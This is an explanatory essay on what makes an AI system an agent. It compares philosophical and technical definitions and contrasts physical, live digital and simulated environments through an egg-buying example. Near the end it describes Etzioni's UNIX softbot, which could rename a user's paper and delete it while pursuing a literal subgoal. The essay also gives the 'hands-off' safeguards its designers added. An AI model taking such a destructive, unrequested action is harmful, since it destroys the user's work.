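# Defining AI agency as the capacity to act in the physical world or in virtual worlds

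## What it means to act in an environment

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in an environment. The environment is whatever the system receives input from and can affect with its output. A robot vacuum cleaner's environment is a flat, a chess program's is a board and an opponent, and a flight-booking program's is a set of websites. On one widespread account, an AI system is an agent if it can act in an environment by communicating, manipulating objects or changing the environment in some other way. Rival definitions add further conditions, such as goals, autonomy or a body.

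Most of the difficulty with this definition lies in the words "act" and "environment". People say that a robot lifting a crate, a program moving money between bank accounts, and a computer-controlled character in a game all act in an environment, but the three may not be doing the same kind of thing or doing it in the same world.

### Two senses of "agent"

The word "agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is "just something that acts", and notes that lawyers and economists mean something else. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, trace the many definitions of software agents back to two ordinary uses of the word: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. Every agent in the second sense is also an agent in the first,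 but a thermostat acts on a room without representing anybody.

The second sense, the legal one, is demanding. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) takes it from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law. Two people, a principal and an agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and is accountable for exceeding the authority given. For example, if the principal allows up to $100 to send a document by overnight mail and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

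Software fits the legal sense of "agent" badly, because it consents to nothing and no court can make it pay $50. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. On the face of it, the bot acted when it bought the eggs. Whether the customer had authorised a purchase at that price, and who is responsible if not, is a separate question. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that a program had technical authorisation to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for the action. Only the other sense of "agent", something that does things, bears on whether a system acts in an environment.

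### The loop of observation and action

An agent receives an observation from its environment and produces an action. The action changes the environment, which then supplies the next observation. A system affects its environment through actuators, such as a motor, a message on a screen or a software command. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* calls an agent together with its environment a "world", and states that anything that does not affect the agent's inputs cannot affect what the agent does.

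Researchers who test web-browsing programs write this loop down in a few symbols. *WebArena* (2023) describes a set of working websites that researchers host themselves for such tests. The environment has a set of possible states, a set of possible actions, a set of possible observations and a transition function *T*, which gives the next state for each combination of state and action. At step *t* the environment is in state *s*ₜ, the program receives the observation *o*ₜ and issues the action *a*ₜ, and then

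*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The new state produces a new observation, *o*ₜ₊₁, and the loop begins again. The program chooses each action based on its instruction, the current observation, and the record of earlier actions and observations. Its choice does not depend directly on the state because the observation covers only part of the state, as *VisualWebArena* (2024) makes explicit.

Suppose a shop has 40 cartons of eggs, the customer's account holds $100, and a carton costs $31.43 with fees. The action "add to cart" puts one carton in the cart and changes nothing else. The action "place order" empties the cart, reduces the stock to 39 and the balance to $68.57, and brings up a confirmation page. The program observes the confirmation page but may never observe the new stock count, even though its own action changed it.

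What counts as a single action depends on where the designer draws the boundary between program and environment. *WEBSERV* (2025) compares several designs. In WebShop, a simulated store, "search" and "purchase" are each a single action. In *WebArena*, the program clicks and types, so a purchase takes a series of smaller actions. In WebAgent, the program writes Python code that operates the browser, so a few lines of code could place the same order.

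*WebArena* also assumes that the transition function is deterministic. The code of each website fixes the function, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. On a public website, other people are shopping too, so an order that would have gone through a minute ago may fail because someone else bought the last item. A model of that website would need a probability for each possible next state.

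More importantly, the notation does not specify what the states are made of. The equation is the same whether a state is the position of a carton on a shelf, a row in a shop's database, or a row in a copy of that database that nobody will ever read.

So one cannot tell from the loop alone which world a system acts in. One has to name the environment before asking whether the system is an agent, because the answer may change with the environment. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot that has only visual sensors. On their account, it is no longer an agent in a place without light, though nothing inside it has changed.

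### Action under a description

The loop also doesn't specify what a system has *done* when its output changes a state. Philosophers have long studied the same problem in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on agency distinguishes a very broad sense, in which any two things in a causal relationship act on each other, from the usual narrow sense, in which agency means performing intentional actions. Acid acts on metal only in the broad sense. AI textbooks use "agent" in a sense somewhere between the two.

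The most influential account of the narrow sense is that of the American philosopher Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a light switch at home, which turns on the light and alerts a prowler outside that the house is occupied. On Davidson's view, the person has done one thing, which can be truly described as moving a finger, flipping the switch, turning on the light, or alerting the prowler. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler", since the person had no idea that anyone was there.

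For Davidson, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the prowler is something the person did, even though they didn't intend to alert anyone. People sometimes shorten this to the claim that one event can be an action under one description and not under another. That version is useful but slightly wrong, because the description changes only whether the action is *intentional*. If the person had stumbled and fallen against the switch, the light would still have come on, but they would not have meant to do it under any description, and Davidson would class the event as something that happened to them.

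An action can also be described by its effects, even those far from the body. Ferrero, in *Intention*, a commentary on Davidson, explains that any effect of an action can supply a description of it, which philosophers call the accordion effect. In one of Davidson's cases, a queen pours poison into a king's ear. When the king later dies, her pouring can be described as a killing, although she did nothing more after it. The description has to be true, however, so a person who flips a light switch has not lit the room if the bulb has burnt out.

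Much of this carries over to software. When a program outputs an order for eggs, it may be sending some text, placing an order, spending $31.43, or paying more than the customer wanted. Which of these descriptions are true depends on what receives the output.

Davidson's test for agency is harder to apply to programs because it requires an intention. In his early work, this meant that a suitable desire and belief caused the act, and people disagree about whether programs have such states. He also held that only an agent's acts can be redescribed in terms of their consequences, so it would be circular to argue that a program is an agent because we describe its output as "buying eggs". We can still usefully ask which descriptions of an output are true without taking a view about the program's mind.

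### Kinds of environment

A *physical environment* is a material setting, such as a kitchen, a road or a warehouse. A *live digital environment* consists of computer systems in actual use, such as a bank's ledger, a mail server or a public website. A *simulated environment* is a computer model of some setting, designed so that events inside it don't affect anything outside. Its builders can usually reset it. Examples include flight simulators and the self-hosted websites of *WebArena*. In 1996, Franklin and Graesser similarly distinguished between agents in the real world; software agents in operating systems, databases and networks; and "artificial life" agents in artificial environments inside a computer.

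Whether an environment is live or simulated depends much more on who relies on the results than on the technology. A copy of a web shop can run the same code and display the same pages as the live shop, but only the live shop has customers waiting for parcels and a bank that moves money.

The term "physical" is useful only for cases where a system's output reaches objects in its surroundings through an actuator. Every computation changes voltages in a chip and gives off heat, so if those effects counted, every running program would act in a physical environment, even one confined to a simulation.

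*Virtual worlds* can fall into more than one of these categories. A virtual world is an interactive, computer-generated world, such as a game. A single-player game on an offline machine is a simulated environment. An online game in which thousands of people build and trade things is also a virtual world, but anyone who empties another player's storeroom there takes something from a real person, who cannot simply ask for a reset. Franklin and Graesser list MUDs, the text-based multiplayer games of the time, alongside databases and networks as environments for software agents.

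Lawyers and philosophers use the word "virtual" differently. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) includes digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems among virtual environments, and gives a robot arm as its physical example. In law, then, "virtual" means roughly "digital", and a bank's ledger is a virtual environment. Philosophers who write about virtual action usually mean interactive, computer-generated worlds, which do not include ledgers.

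The OECD, which has a very similar definition of an AI system, used to write "real or virtual environments" but has replaced "real" with "physical". The older wording suggested that nothing virtual could be real, which is a contested philosophical claim.

### One program in five settings

Imagine the same language model, a program that produces text, running in five different settings with no internal changes. In each one, its instruction is to get a dozen eggs at a reasonable price, and at some point it outputs "buy one carton."

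| Setting | What receives the output | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed game | A shop inside a game with no other players | The program's character has eggs and fewer coins |
| Sandbox | A copy of a web shop on a test machine | A test database contains an order, until someone resets it |
| Advice | A person reading a screen | The person has read a suggestion and may or may not order eggs |
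| Live shop | A public web shop, with access to a customer's payment account | The customer has $31.43 less and the shop owes them a carton |
| Stockroom | The controller of a robot arm | A carton has moved from a shelf to a crate |

A sandbox copy of an online shop can work exactly like the live one. For a task such as ordering eggs, the scoring rule in *WebArena* checks whether the program has placed an order, and in the copied shop it has, although nobody will deliver the eggs. One could say that the program ordered eggs in a small, artificial shop, or that it carried out the steps of ordering without ordering anything.

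Advice has a *mediated effect* on the world, one that occurs only because a person acts on the system's output. Riedl and Desai describe text-only systems as relatively passive for this reason, though not as harmless, since text can defame people or damage their mental health. *Agents Situated in Environments* uses a broader definition of agent, which includes a diagnostic advising system whose perceptions and actions both pass through people. The difference between advising and buying can also be very small. Removing the button on which the customer clicks "confirm" turns the third setting into the fourth, and the European Commission treats a recommendation that takes effect automatically as a decision.

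The live shop also involves people, but at a later step. Money leaves the account without anyone's approval, but workers pack the eggs and a courier carries them to the customer's kitchen. If a human link weakens the claim that the program acted when it gave advice, the courier may weaken it here too, unless the payment was already the whole act. The robot arm moves eggs with nobody in between, and it can do so without a purchase, since a carton can go from shelf to crate without changing owner.

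In which of the five cases does the program act? When it does, is it acting in the game's world, the test machine's, the customer's, or the one that contains the eggs?

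## Definitions of an agent and what each lets in

Whether each of the five egg-buying programs is an agent depends partly on the definition of "agent", and researchers have never agreed on one. In 1996 Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions and suspected that each was based on the examples its author had in mind.

### From sensing and acting to negotiating

Russell and Norvig's definition is the broadest of the ten. Their 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which later writers mostly call actuators. This includes thermostats, which Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides adapted from the textbook, lists alongside humans, robots and "softbots".

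Other researchers added conditions. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab required an agent to act autonomously in a complex, dynamic environment to achieve the goals or tasks it was designed for. But her definition sets no threshold for complexity, and Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether it excludes a payroll program, which has a task and works on a staff list that keeps changing.

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined agency by a list of properties. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) summarises their "weak" notion of agency as four properties: autonomy, the social ability to interact with other agents, perception of the environment with a timely response to it, and initiative in pursuing goals. Their "stronger" notion adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Even the weak notion excludes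 a system that never interacts with other agents, however skilfully it handles its surroundings. Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would qualify.

Michael Coen of MIT's AI Lab developed SodaBot, a toolkit for building software agents. He defined these agents as programs that hold dialogues, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information. Because this definition is nearly all about communication, it seems to exclude almost all ordinary programs, along with any robot that stacks crates without communicating. Brustoloni's definition, by contrast, excludes software because it requires action in the real world.

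These definitions can't be ordered from loose to strict, because a silent warehouse robot satisfies Maes's definition but not SodaBot's, and a program that only chats may satisfy SodaBot's but not Maes's.

### The payroll program and the thermostat

Franklin and Graesser thought that Russell and Norvig's definition, taken at face value, was empty. If the environment is whatever provides a program's input and receives its output, and if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, then every program is an agent, because every program has input and output. To distinguish agents from other programs, one has to restrict what counts as an environment, as sensing or as acting.

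Russell and Norvig wrote that the notion of an agent is meant as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. On that view, one can describe a payroll program as an agent, but there is little point in doing so. Franklin and Graesser quote the remark with some sympathy and concede that any sharp definition will fail in borderline cases, but they propose one anyway.

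Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. They count goals that a designer has built in as the agent's own, so the agenda condition is weaker than it sounds. They exclude systems mainly through two other conditions, feedback and continuity. The feedback condition requires a loop of observation and action, in which what the system does now affects what it senses next.

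A payroll program fails both conditions. It reads hours and pay rates and produces payslips, and the payslips would not normally change what it reads next time. It also runs once and then stays idle until someone runs it again. Franklin and Graesser say that a spell checker that goes through a document on request is typically not an agent either, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might well be.

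A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It measures the temperature and switches the heater, which warms the room and changes the next measurement. This continues for as long as the power is on. Franklin and Graesser accept that the thermostat is an agent and put it at the very bottom of the scale, with one or two senses and a single action.

The definition probably has to admit some payroll programs after all, as very feeble agents. Real payroll software often keeps running totals for tax purposes, so this month's output becomes part of next month's input, which meets the feedback condition. Only the continuity condition then excludes the program, and whether a program meets it can depend on how it is scheduled. When discussing a definition from IBM, Franklin and Graesser wonder about a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month". If a thermostat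 that takes a reading every minute runs continuously enough, it's hard to say why a program that takes one every month doesn't.

Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed" requires only that the system sense and act in *some* environment. Franklin and Graesser ask about a particular environment, so their robot with visual sensors stops being an agent in the dark. A change of surroundings can also break the feedback condition. If an electrician wires a thermostat in one flat to the heater in the flat next door, the thermostat still measures and switches, but its switching no longer affects its own readings, so it is no longer an agent with respect to its own flat.

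The same point separates some of the egg-buying cases. In the sandbox, the program places an order and reads the confirmation page, so the loop closes inside the test machine. A program that gives one piece of advice and then stops has no loop. If the customer writes back, the loop runs through the customer.

### Acting differently if the world worked differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition separates agents from systems like a thermostat, which affects its own readings but cannot detect whether its switching does any good.

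The definition therefore concerns what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it does now. Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

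Their small example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when it is on the left. The chance of that is

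*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

Suppose an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Choosing right now succeeds with a chance of only 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. A live mouse that has had enough trials to discover the change will go left and get back to 0.70. A clockwork mouse that always runs right would have done as well as the live one before the change, so nobody could have told them apart by their results, but it keeps running right afterwards. The experimenter could instead keep *q* at its original value and make the ice worse, with *p* = 0.25. The live mouse should then aim left to slip right.

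Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to label some variables as decisions and others as goals. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, two of which are hard to meet outside toy cases. Agents must choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to alter each part of the system in a way the agents can respond to.

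A thermostat fails this definition. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They treat most programs that learn by reinforcement, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, the same way. The training process is an agent because it adapts to changes in the environment, but the trained program generally isn't one once its developers have frozen its policy.

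The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one example, a learning program has a "critic" that predicts rewards and an "actor" that uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents, while a coarser but also accurate model contains one. Agency is therefore relative here too, but to a choice of description rather than to an environment.

Language models make this relativity harder to ignore. A deployed model's weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay the same from one task to the next. But if a shop posts a notice on its website that the "place order" button now cancels orders, the model can read the notice and click something else. One could describe this as a new policy, or as the old policy responding to a new observation. The same is true of a person who reads the notice, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly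 because one can tell them about such changes in ordinary language. It seems hard not to count a language model as an agent too when it responds in the same way.

### Six systems compared

In the verdicts below, the thermostat is an ordinary wall model, and the payroll program runs monthly and keeps no running totals. The chatbot answers messages and has no tools. The language model with tools works through a shopping task on live websites. The game-playing program learned to play a video game through reinforcement learning and no longer learns. The robot fetches crates without communicating with anyone.

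| System | Russell and Norvig | Maes | Wooldridge and Jennings (weak notion) | SodaBot | Franklin and Graesser | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Doubtful, a room is simple | No | No | Yes | Only with its design process |
| Payroll program | Yes, if any input is sensing | Unclear | Doubtful | No | No | Only with its design process |
| Chatbot | Yes | Doubtful, it waits for messages | Doubtful, it takes no initiative | Yes | Borderline | Depends on the model's variables |
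| Language model with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it deals with others | Yes | Depends on the model's variables |
| Game-playing program | Yes | Yes, if the game is complex | No | No | Yes | Only with its training process |
| Robot | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only if it can relearn |

Franklin and Graesser state whether the thermostat and the payroll program count as agents, and Kenton and colleagues do the same for the thermostat and trained game-playing programs. Most of the other entries apply a definition's wording to a system its author wasn't discussing, and several are open to dispute.

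The chatbot is the most awkward case for Franklin and Graesser's definition. Its replies influence what the user types next, so it satisfies the feedback condition for as long as the conversation lasts. But in the discussion before the definition, they say that an agent needs no other entity to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. A chatbot depends on a person for both. They left this requirement out of the definition itself, so whether a chatbot qualifies depends on whether one adds it.

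The SodaBot column requires the ability to hold a dialogue. Only a few experimental programs could do this in 1996, but today any chatbot can, including those that do little else.

### Goals and where they come from

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung argues that a system must have at least minimal goals to be an agent, so affecting the world isn't enough. Dung scores systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's mediation), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Autonomy includes starting to act unprompted and, at higher levels, relying on learning over built-in knowledge. Dung's example is a robot that picks each of its movements at random. Such a robot could knock over a shelf of eggs without anyone's help, and it looks autonomous and efficacious, but nothing it does has any systematic purpose.

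Even simple systems can have goals in this minimal sense. Dung follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. It often helps to think of a chess program as trying to capture the queen, but it doesn't help to think of a pocket calculator as trying to get sums right, because the calculator doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. A thermostat seems to have a goal by this standard, since it brings the room back to 20 °C whether an open window has cooled it or a hot oven has warmed it.

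Dung's account also conflicts with the capacity-to-act definition because it allows agency without efficacy. On this account, a language model without tools has no efficacy, because it only produces text, but it does have the goal of predicting text accurately. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, also lack efficacy but are still agents. If Dung is right, the power to change an environment is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency. One could object to the claim that it isn't necessary by saying that producing text for a reader already changes the environment, so both examples have the power to act.

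Patrick Butlin, another philosopher, requires an agent to have goals with a particular history. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when it has *learned* to produce a behaviour in response to something in its surroundings, as a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Butlin objects that this would make AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, an agent. AlexNet learned to label pictures of pandas "panda", but it isn't pursuing anything. During training, it received the correct label after each picture, and its answer didn't affect which picture came next.

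Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games. Nobody gave DQN the correct move. It saw the screen and the change in the score, and its moves determined what it saw next. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it kept an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect. After each move, it adjusted the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

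where *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a game gives no points for picking up a key and 10 points for opening a door with it. The program uses *γ* = 0.9, starts with all estimates at zero, and corrects each error in full. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 9, although that action has never scored a point. The program will now pick up the key because doing so lets it open the door later.

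Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks this sensitivity to instrumental value. On this view, an agent produces some of its outputs as a result of learning, and the learning process must respond to how outputs lead to later inputs and rewards. A robot programmed with an efficient route through one maze isn't an agent, because it never learned the route. Nor is a program that learned to copy DQN's moves from a list of correct answers, even if it plays identically.

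Butlin therefore disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a trained program that no longer learns is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say it generally isn't, because it wouldn't adapt if its actions started to have different effects. Butlin says it still is, because the right kind of learning explains what it does. Butlin's test helps explain why a system behaves as it does, but it is much less useful for finding out what a system can do to its surroundings, since DQN and its perfect copy would have the same effects on any game.

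Butlin also argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during that training don't affect their later inputs. This argument doesn't apply to a model that has learned to complete multi-step tasks through reinforcement learning, where each click or command changes what the model sees next. Such a model seems to satisfy Butlin's conditions in much the same way as DQN does.

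Whether any of these systems acts for *reasons* is more controversial. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems do if they use a model of the environment to search ahead through the consequences of their actions. Dung replies that this is only a more advanced way of pursuing goals, and suggests that for a reason to be the system's own, the system may need beliefs and the ability to reflect on its reasons and to endorse or reject them. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires something close to Butlin's forward search for agency in general, namely that an agent can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. A DQN-style player, which stores the value of picking up a key without representing what happens next, would be an agent for Butlin but apparently not on this account.

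### Agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) argues that with systems such as ChatGPT, people have separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand, reflect or be intelligent. Skilful action without a mind is new to us, because we are used to seeing the two together in animals, and people once attributed both to gods and spirits.

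Floridi's article shows a chatbot failing a riddle about the only daughter of Laura's mother, and Floridi treats such mistakes as signs that the system understood nothing. Current models solve riddles like that easily, so this part of the evidence is now weaker. The conceptual claim depends less on such mistakes, because one can still ask whether a system that succeeds does so by understanding. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier doesn't accept Floridi's view that such models have no intelligence. Van Lier also questions Floridi's view that they are agents, because an agent should be something that things can be "up to".

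Even Floridi requires an agent to do more than cause changes. A sea wave changes the beach, but it can't learn to change it differently or better, and for Floridi this distinguishes it from an artificial agent. In earlier work with J. W. Sanders, Floridi used three criteria for agency: interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity. *From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that an octopus's tentacles meet all three, and that we still shouldn't attribute agency to a tentacle. Defenders of the criteria could reply that a tentacle is a minor agent within a larger one. Franklin and Graesser allow agents to have subagents, and describe a robot in which each control layer is itself an agent.

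Other critics accept that machines have goals of a kind but object that those goals come from outside the machine. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency, because they operate within objectives that people programmed in advance. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar conclusion about language models. They hold that an agent must be an individual in its own right, have its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They argue that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

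Franklin and Graesser counted designed-in goals as an agent's own, so there is a disagreement here, but its importance depends on the question. The origin of a system's goals may matter a great deal to whether it deserves blame or has interests we should respect, but it matters much less to whether the system can empty a bank account. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium in Montreal, Facal (2026) describes the same split between disciplines, writing that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, which creates tension with the philosophical senses of the word.

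Minimal goals, by contrast, affect what a system will do to its environment. If there is a barrier in front of the egg shelf, a robot that is trying to reach the eggs will look for a way around it, while the random robot will get past only by luck. Both can break eggs, so knowing that a robot can act is enough to conclude that the eggs are at risk, but not to judge how well the barrier protects them.

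### Has the word lost its use?

Bent thinks the confusion has become harmful. Two papers at the same recent AI conference had "agents" in their titles. The agents in one were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other were programs trained by reinforcement learning to play hide and seek and find treasure. Companies also define the term differently. The AI company Anthropic reserves it for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software firm LangChain applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. Bent worries that tests of "agents" built on different assumptions can't be compared, and that policymakers will adopt whichever definition is readily available.

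Bent's article credits Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook with a definition that includes autonomy, persistence, adaptation and the pursuit of goals. The sentence that Franklin and Graesser quote from the same book includes only sensing and acting.

Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must measurably affect its environment, pursue goals through plans of several steps, and keep a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three can still differ by degree, for instance in how autonomous they are or how well they learn. A thermostat fails because it doesn't plan. A basic chatbot, which Bent regards as a simple mapping from input to output, also fails.

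Timaite and Castelle would probably find this list too narrow in another way, because *Agents Without Agency* contests the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. The first requirement already involves more than the individual system, since a system's effects depend on what it is connected to. This requirement is also hard to apply. Bent requires actions that "meaningfully and persistently" alter the environment, and so excludes basic chatbots. Yet a chatbot's advice can lead someone to sell a house, while a program with a full set of tools may change nothing except a test database that its developers wipe every night.

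## Whether an agent needs a place in the physical world

Some definitions of an agent would exclude a program that changes only a test database. In 1991 the computer scientist Brustoloni defined autonomous agents as systems capable of "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world". Franklin and Graesser, who quote the definition, add that Brustoloni's agents must also respond promptly to external events that can happen at any time. The definition excludes software only if "the real world" means the physical world, as Franklin and Graesser assume. On that reading, the program that controls the robot arm would be the only agent among the five egg-buying programs.

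But "real" can also mean "not make-believe". On that reading, the definition excludes the closed game and the sandbox but includes the program in the live shop, which has spent a customer's money. Brustoloni may have meant something like this, since Franklin and Graesser also describe a taxonomy of *software* agents that Brustoloni published the same year. Which reading makes the better definition depends on what physical surroundings have that computer systems lack. Two AI researchers argued about almost the same question in the early 1990s.

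### Brooks's case for robots

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that researchers should build and test intelligence in physical robots. He was writing about intelligence rather than agency, but his argument supports the physical reading of Brustoloni's definition if acting in a model world is too easy to count as acting.

Most AI programs of the time received a description of a problem, solved it, and then received another. Their only world was a model whose physics a programmer had written. They perceived this world perfectly, and every action worked as intended. Often their knowledge of the world and the world itself were the same data. Brooks objected that a world like this has no surprises and no continuing history.

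Even the robots of the period did much of their work inside models. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks describes the rooms where the Stanford Research Institute tested a robot called Shakey around 1970. They were carefully lit and held only large painted blocks and wedges, and dark rubber baseboards showed clearly where the walls met the floor. Shakey built a model of the room from camera images, and a planning program then worked entirely within that model. Another early robot, the Cart, failed when the sun moved, because the moving shadows caused errors in its estimate of its position. Researchers had assumed they could solve the static case first and deal with a changing world later, but according to Brooks, nobody ever extended these robots in that way.

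Brooks wanted robots to be both *situated* and *embodied*. A situated system responds to its current surroundings, and an embodied one has a body, so its actions immediately affect its own sensations. Brooks's example of a system that is situated but not embodied is an airline reservation system, whose answers change as its database changes but which only sends and receives messages. His example of one that is embodied but not situated is an industrial spray-painting robot, which has to correct for gravity but goes through the same movements whatever the shape of the object in front of it. The egg-buying program in the live shop resembles the airline system.

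Brooks insists on a body partly because a physical test is harder to fudge. A researcher who simulates a robot's camera can assume a clear picture, but one who uses a real camera has to work with whatever picture it produces. Researchers who switch from simulation to real robots usually find that the problems they had worried about hardly arise, while perception and movement, which had seemed easy, become major obstacles. Brooks wrote that a physical test leaves "no room for cheating", then admitted in a footnote that it leaves some, because researchers can simplify the robot's surroundings. Shakey's rubber baseboards are a good example.

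Brooks's other reason concerns how symbols get their meaning. A program that reasons with symbols can explain each one only in terms of others, as a dictionary does, but the explanations have to end somewhere. Brooks thinks they can end only in physical contact with the world.

Brooks also appeals to evolution, which took much longer to perfect perception and movement than to add what we usually call intelligence. He infers that the later abilities need the earlier ones as a basis. Progress in AI has since undermined this inference. Barandiaran and Almendros recall that critics of AI once thought open conversation and humour required an embodied common sense that machines could not have, whereas language models now hold conversations and explain jokes. Having a body may still be the best way to learn physical tasks such as carrying eggs, but some of what we call intelligence evidently doesn't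 require one.

### Etzioni's softbots

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni (1993) accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real-world environments, but said that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Brooks's own spray-painting robot seems to show that they aren't sufficient. To show that they aren't necessary, Etzioni proposed using operating systems and databases as real-world environments and "softbots" (software robots) as the agents.

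Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, describe a softbot named Rodney, presumably after Brooks. Rodney's actuators were commands in the UNIX operating system that changed something, such as moving or compressing a file, and its sensors were commands that reported something, such as the names of files in a directory. A user could tell Rodney to compress large, old files at midnight, or to display any new post on the "market" bulletin board that contained the string "bicycle".

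Rodney worked in UNIX, which had not been designed for it. Other users logged in and out, and renamed and deleted files, so Rodney's information often went out of date. UNIX was also far too big for any program to model completely. Etzioni and colleagues therefore allowed statements in Rodney's model to be true, false or unknown. They also had Rodney carry out some steps of a plan before working out the rest, because it might need the result of one command to choose the next.

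Etzioni and colleagues give an example of how a planner can go wrong in such an environment. Suppose a user wants to delete a file called "core-dump". Rodney first needs to identify a file with that name. If its subgoal is only that some file should have the name, Rodney can rename the user's paper "core-dump", and will then delete the paper. Etzioni and colleagues prevented this by marking certain subgoals "find-out", which means roughly that Rodney must establish whether something is true without changing it. A "hands-off" mark means that Rodney must leave something alone, for instance that it must not delete any files.

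UNIX is a good answer to Brooks's complaint about model worlds because it has surprises and a continuing history, and the software agent Rodney can have a wrong model of it. Brooks had already partly conceded the point when he counted an airline reservation system as situated.

Etzioni's reply also weakens the argument that only a physical test is a real test. A robot that has worked in an office has shown that it can cope with offices, but it may not be able to cope with a computer network. Shakey showed only that it could cope with some very unusual rooms. It seems better to say that a system has proved itself in a particular environment, physical or not.

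The case for software agents doesn't answer Brooks's point about perception and movement. A UNIX command that lists files gives an exact list, whereas a camera pointed at a shelf gives a noisy image in which one carton may hide another. Etzioni and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as an advantage, because software lets researchers avoid problems such as sensory noise and representing shapes and liquids. They call these problems peripheral, while Brooks thinks they are most of what an intelligent system has to deal with. This is probably their main disagreement, but it matters more to a theory of intelligence than to a definition of agency, because a software agent such as Rodney has a real effect when it deletes someone's paper, however easy the paper was to find.

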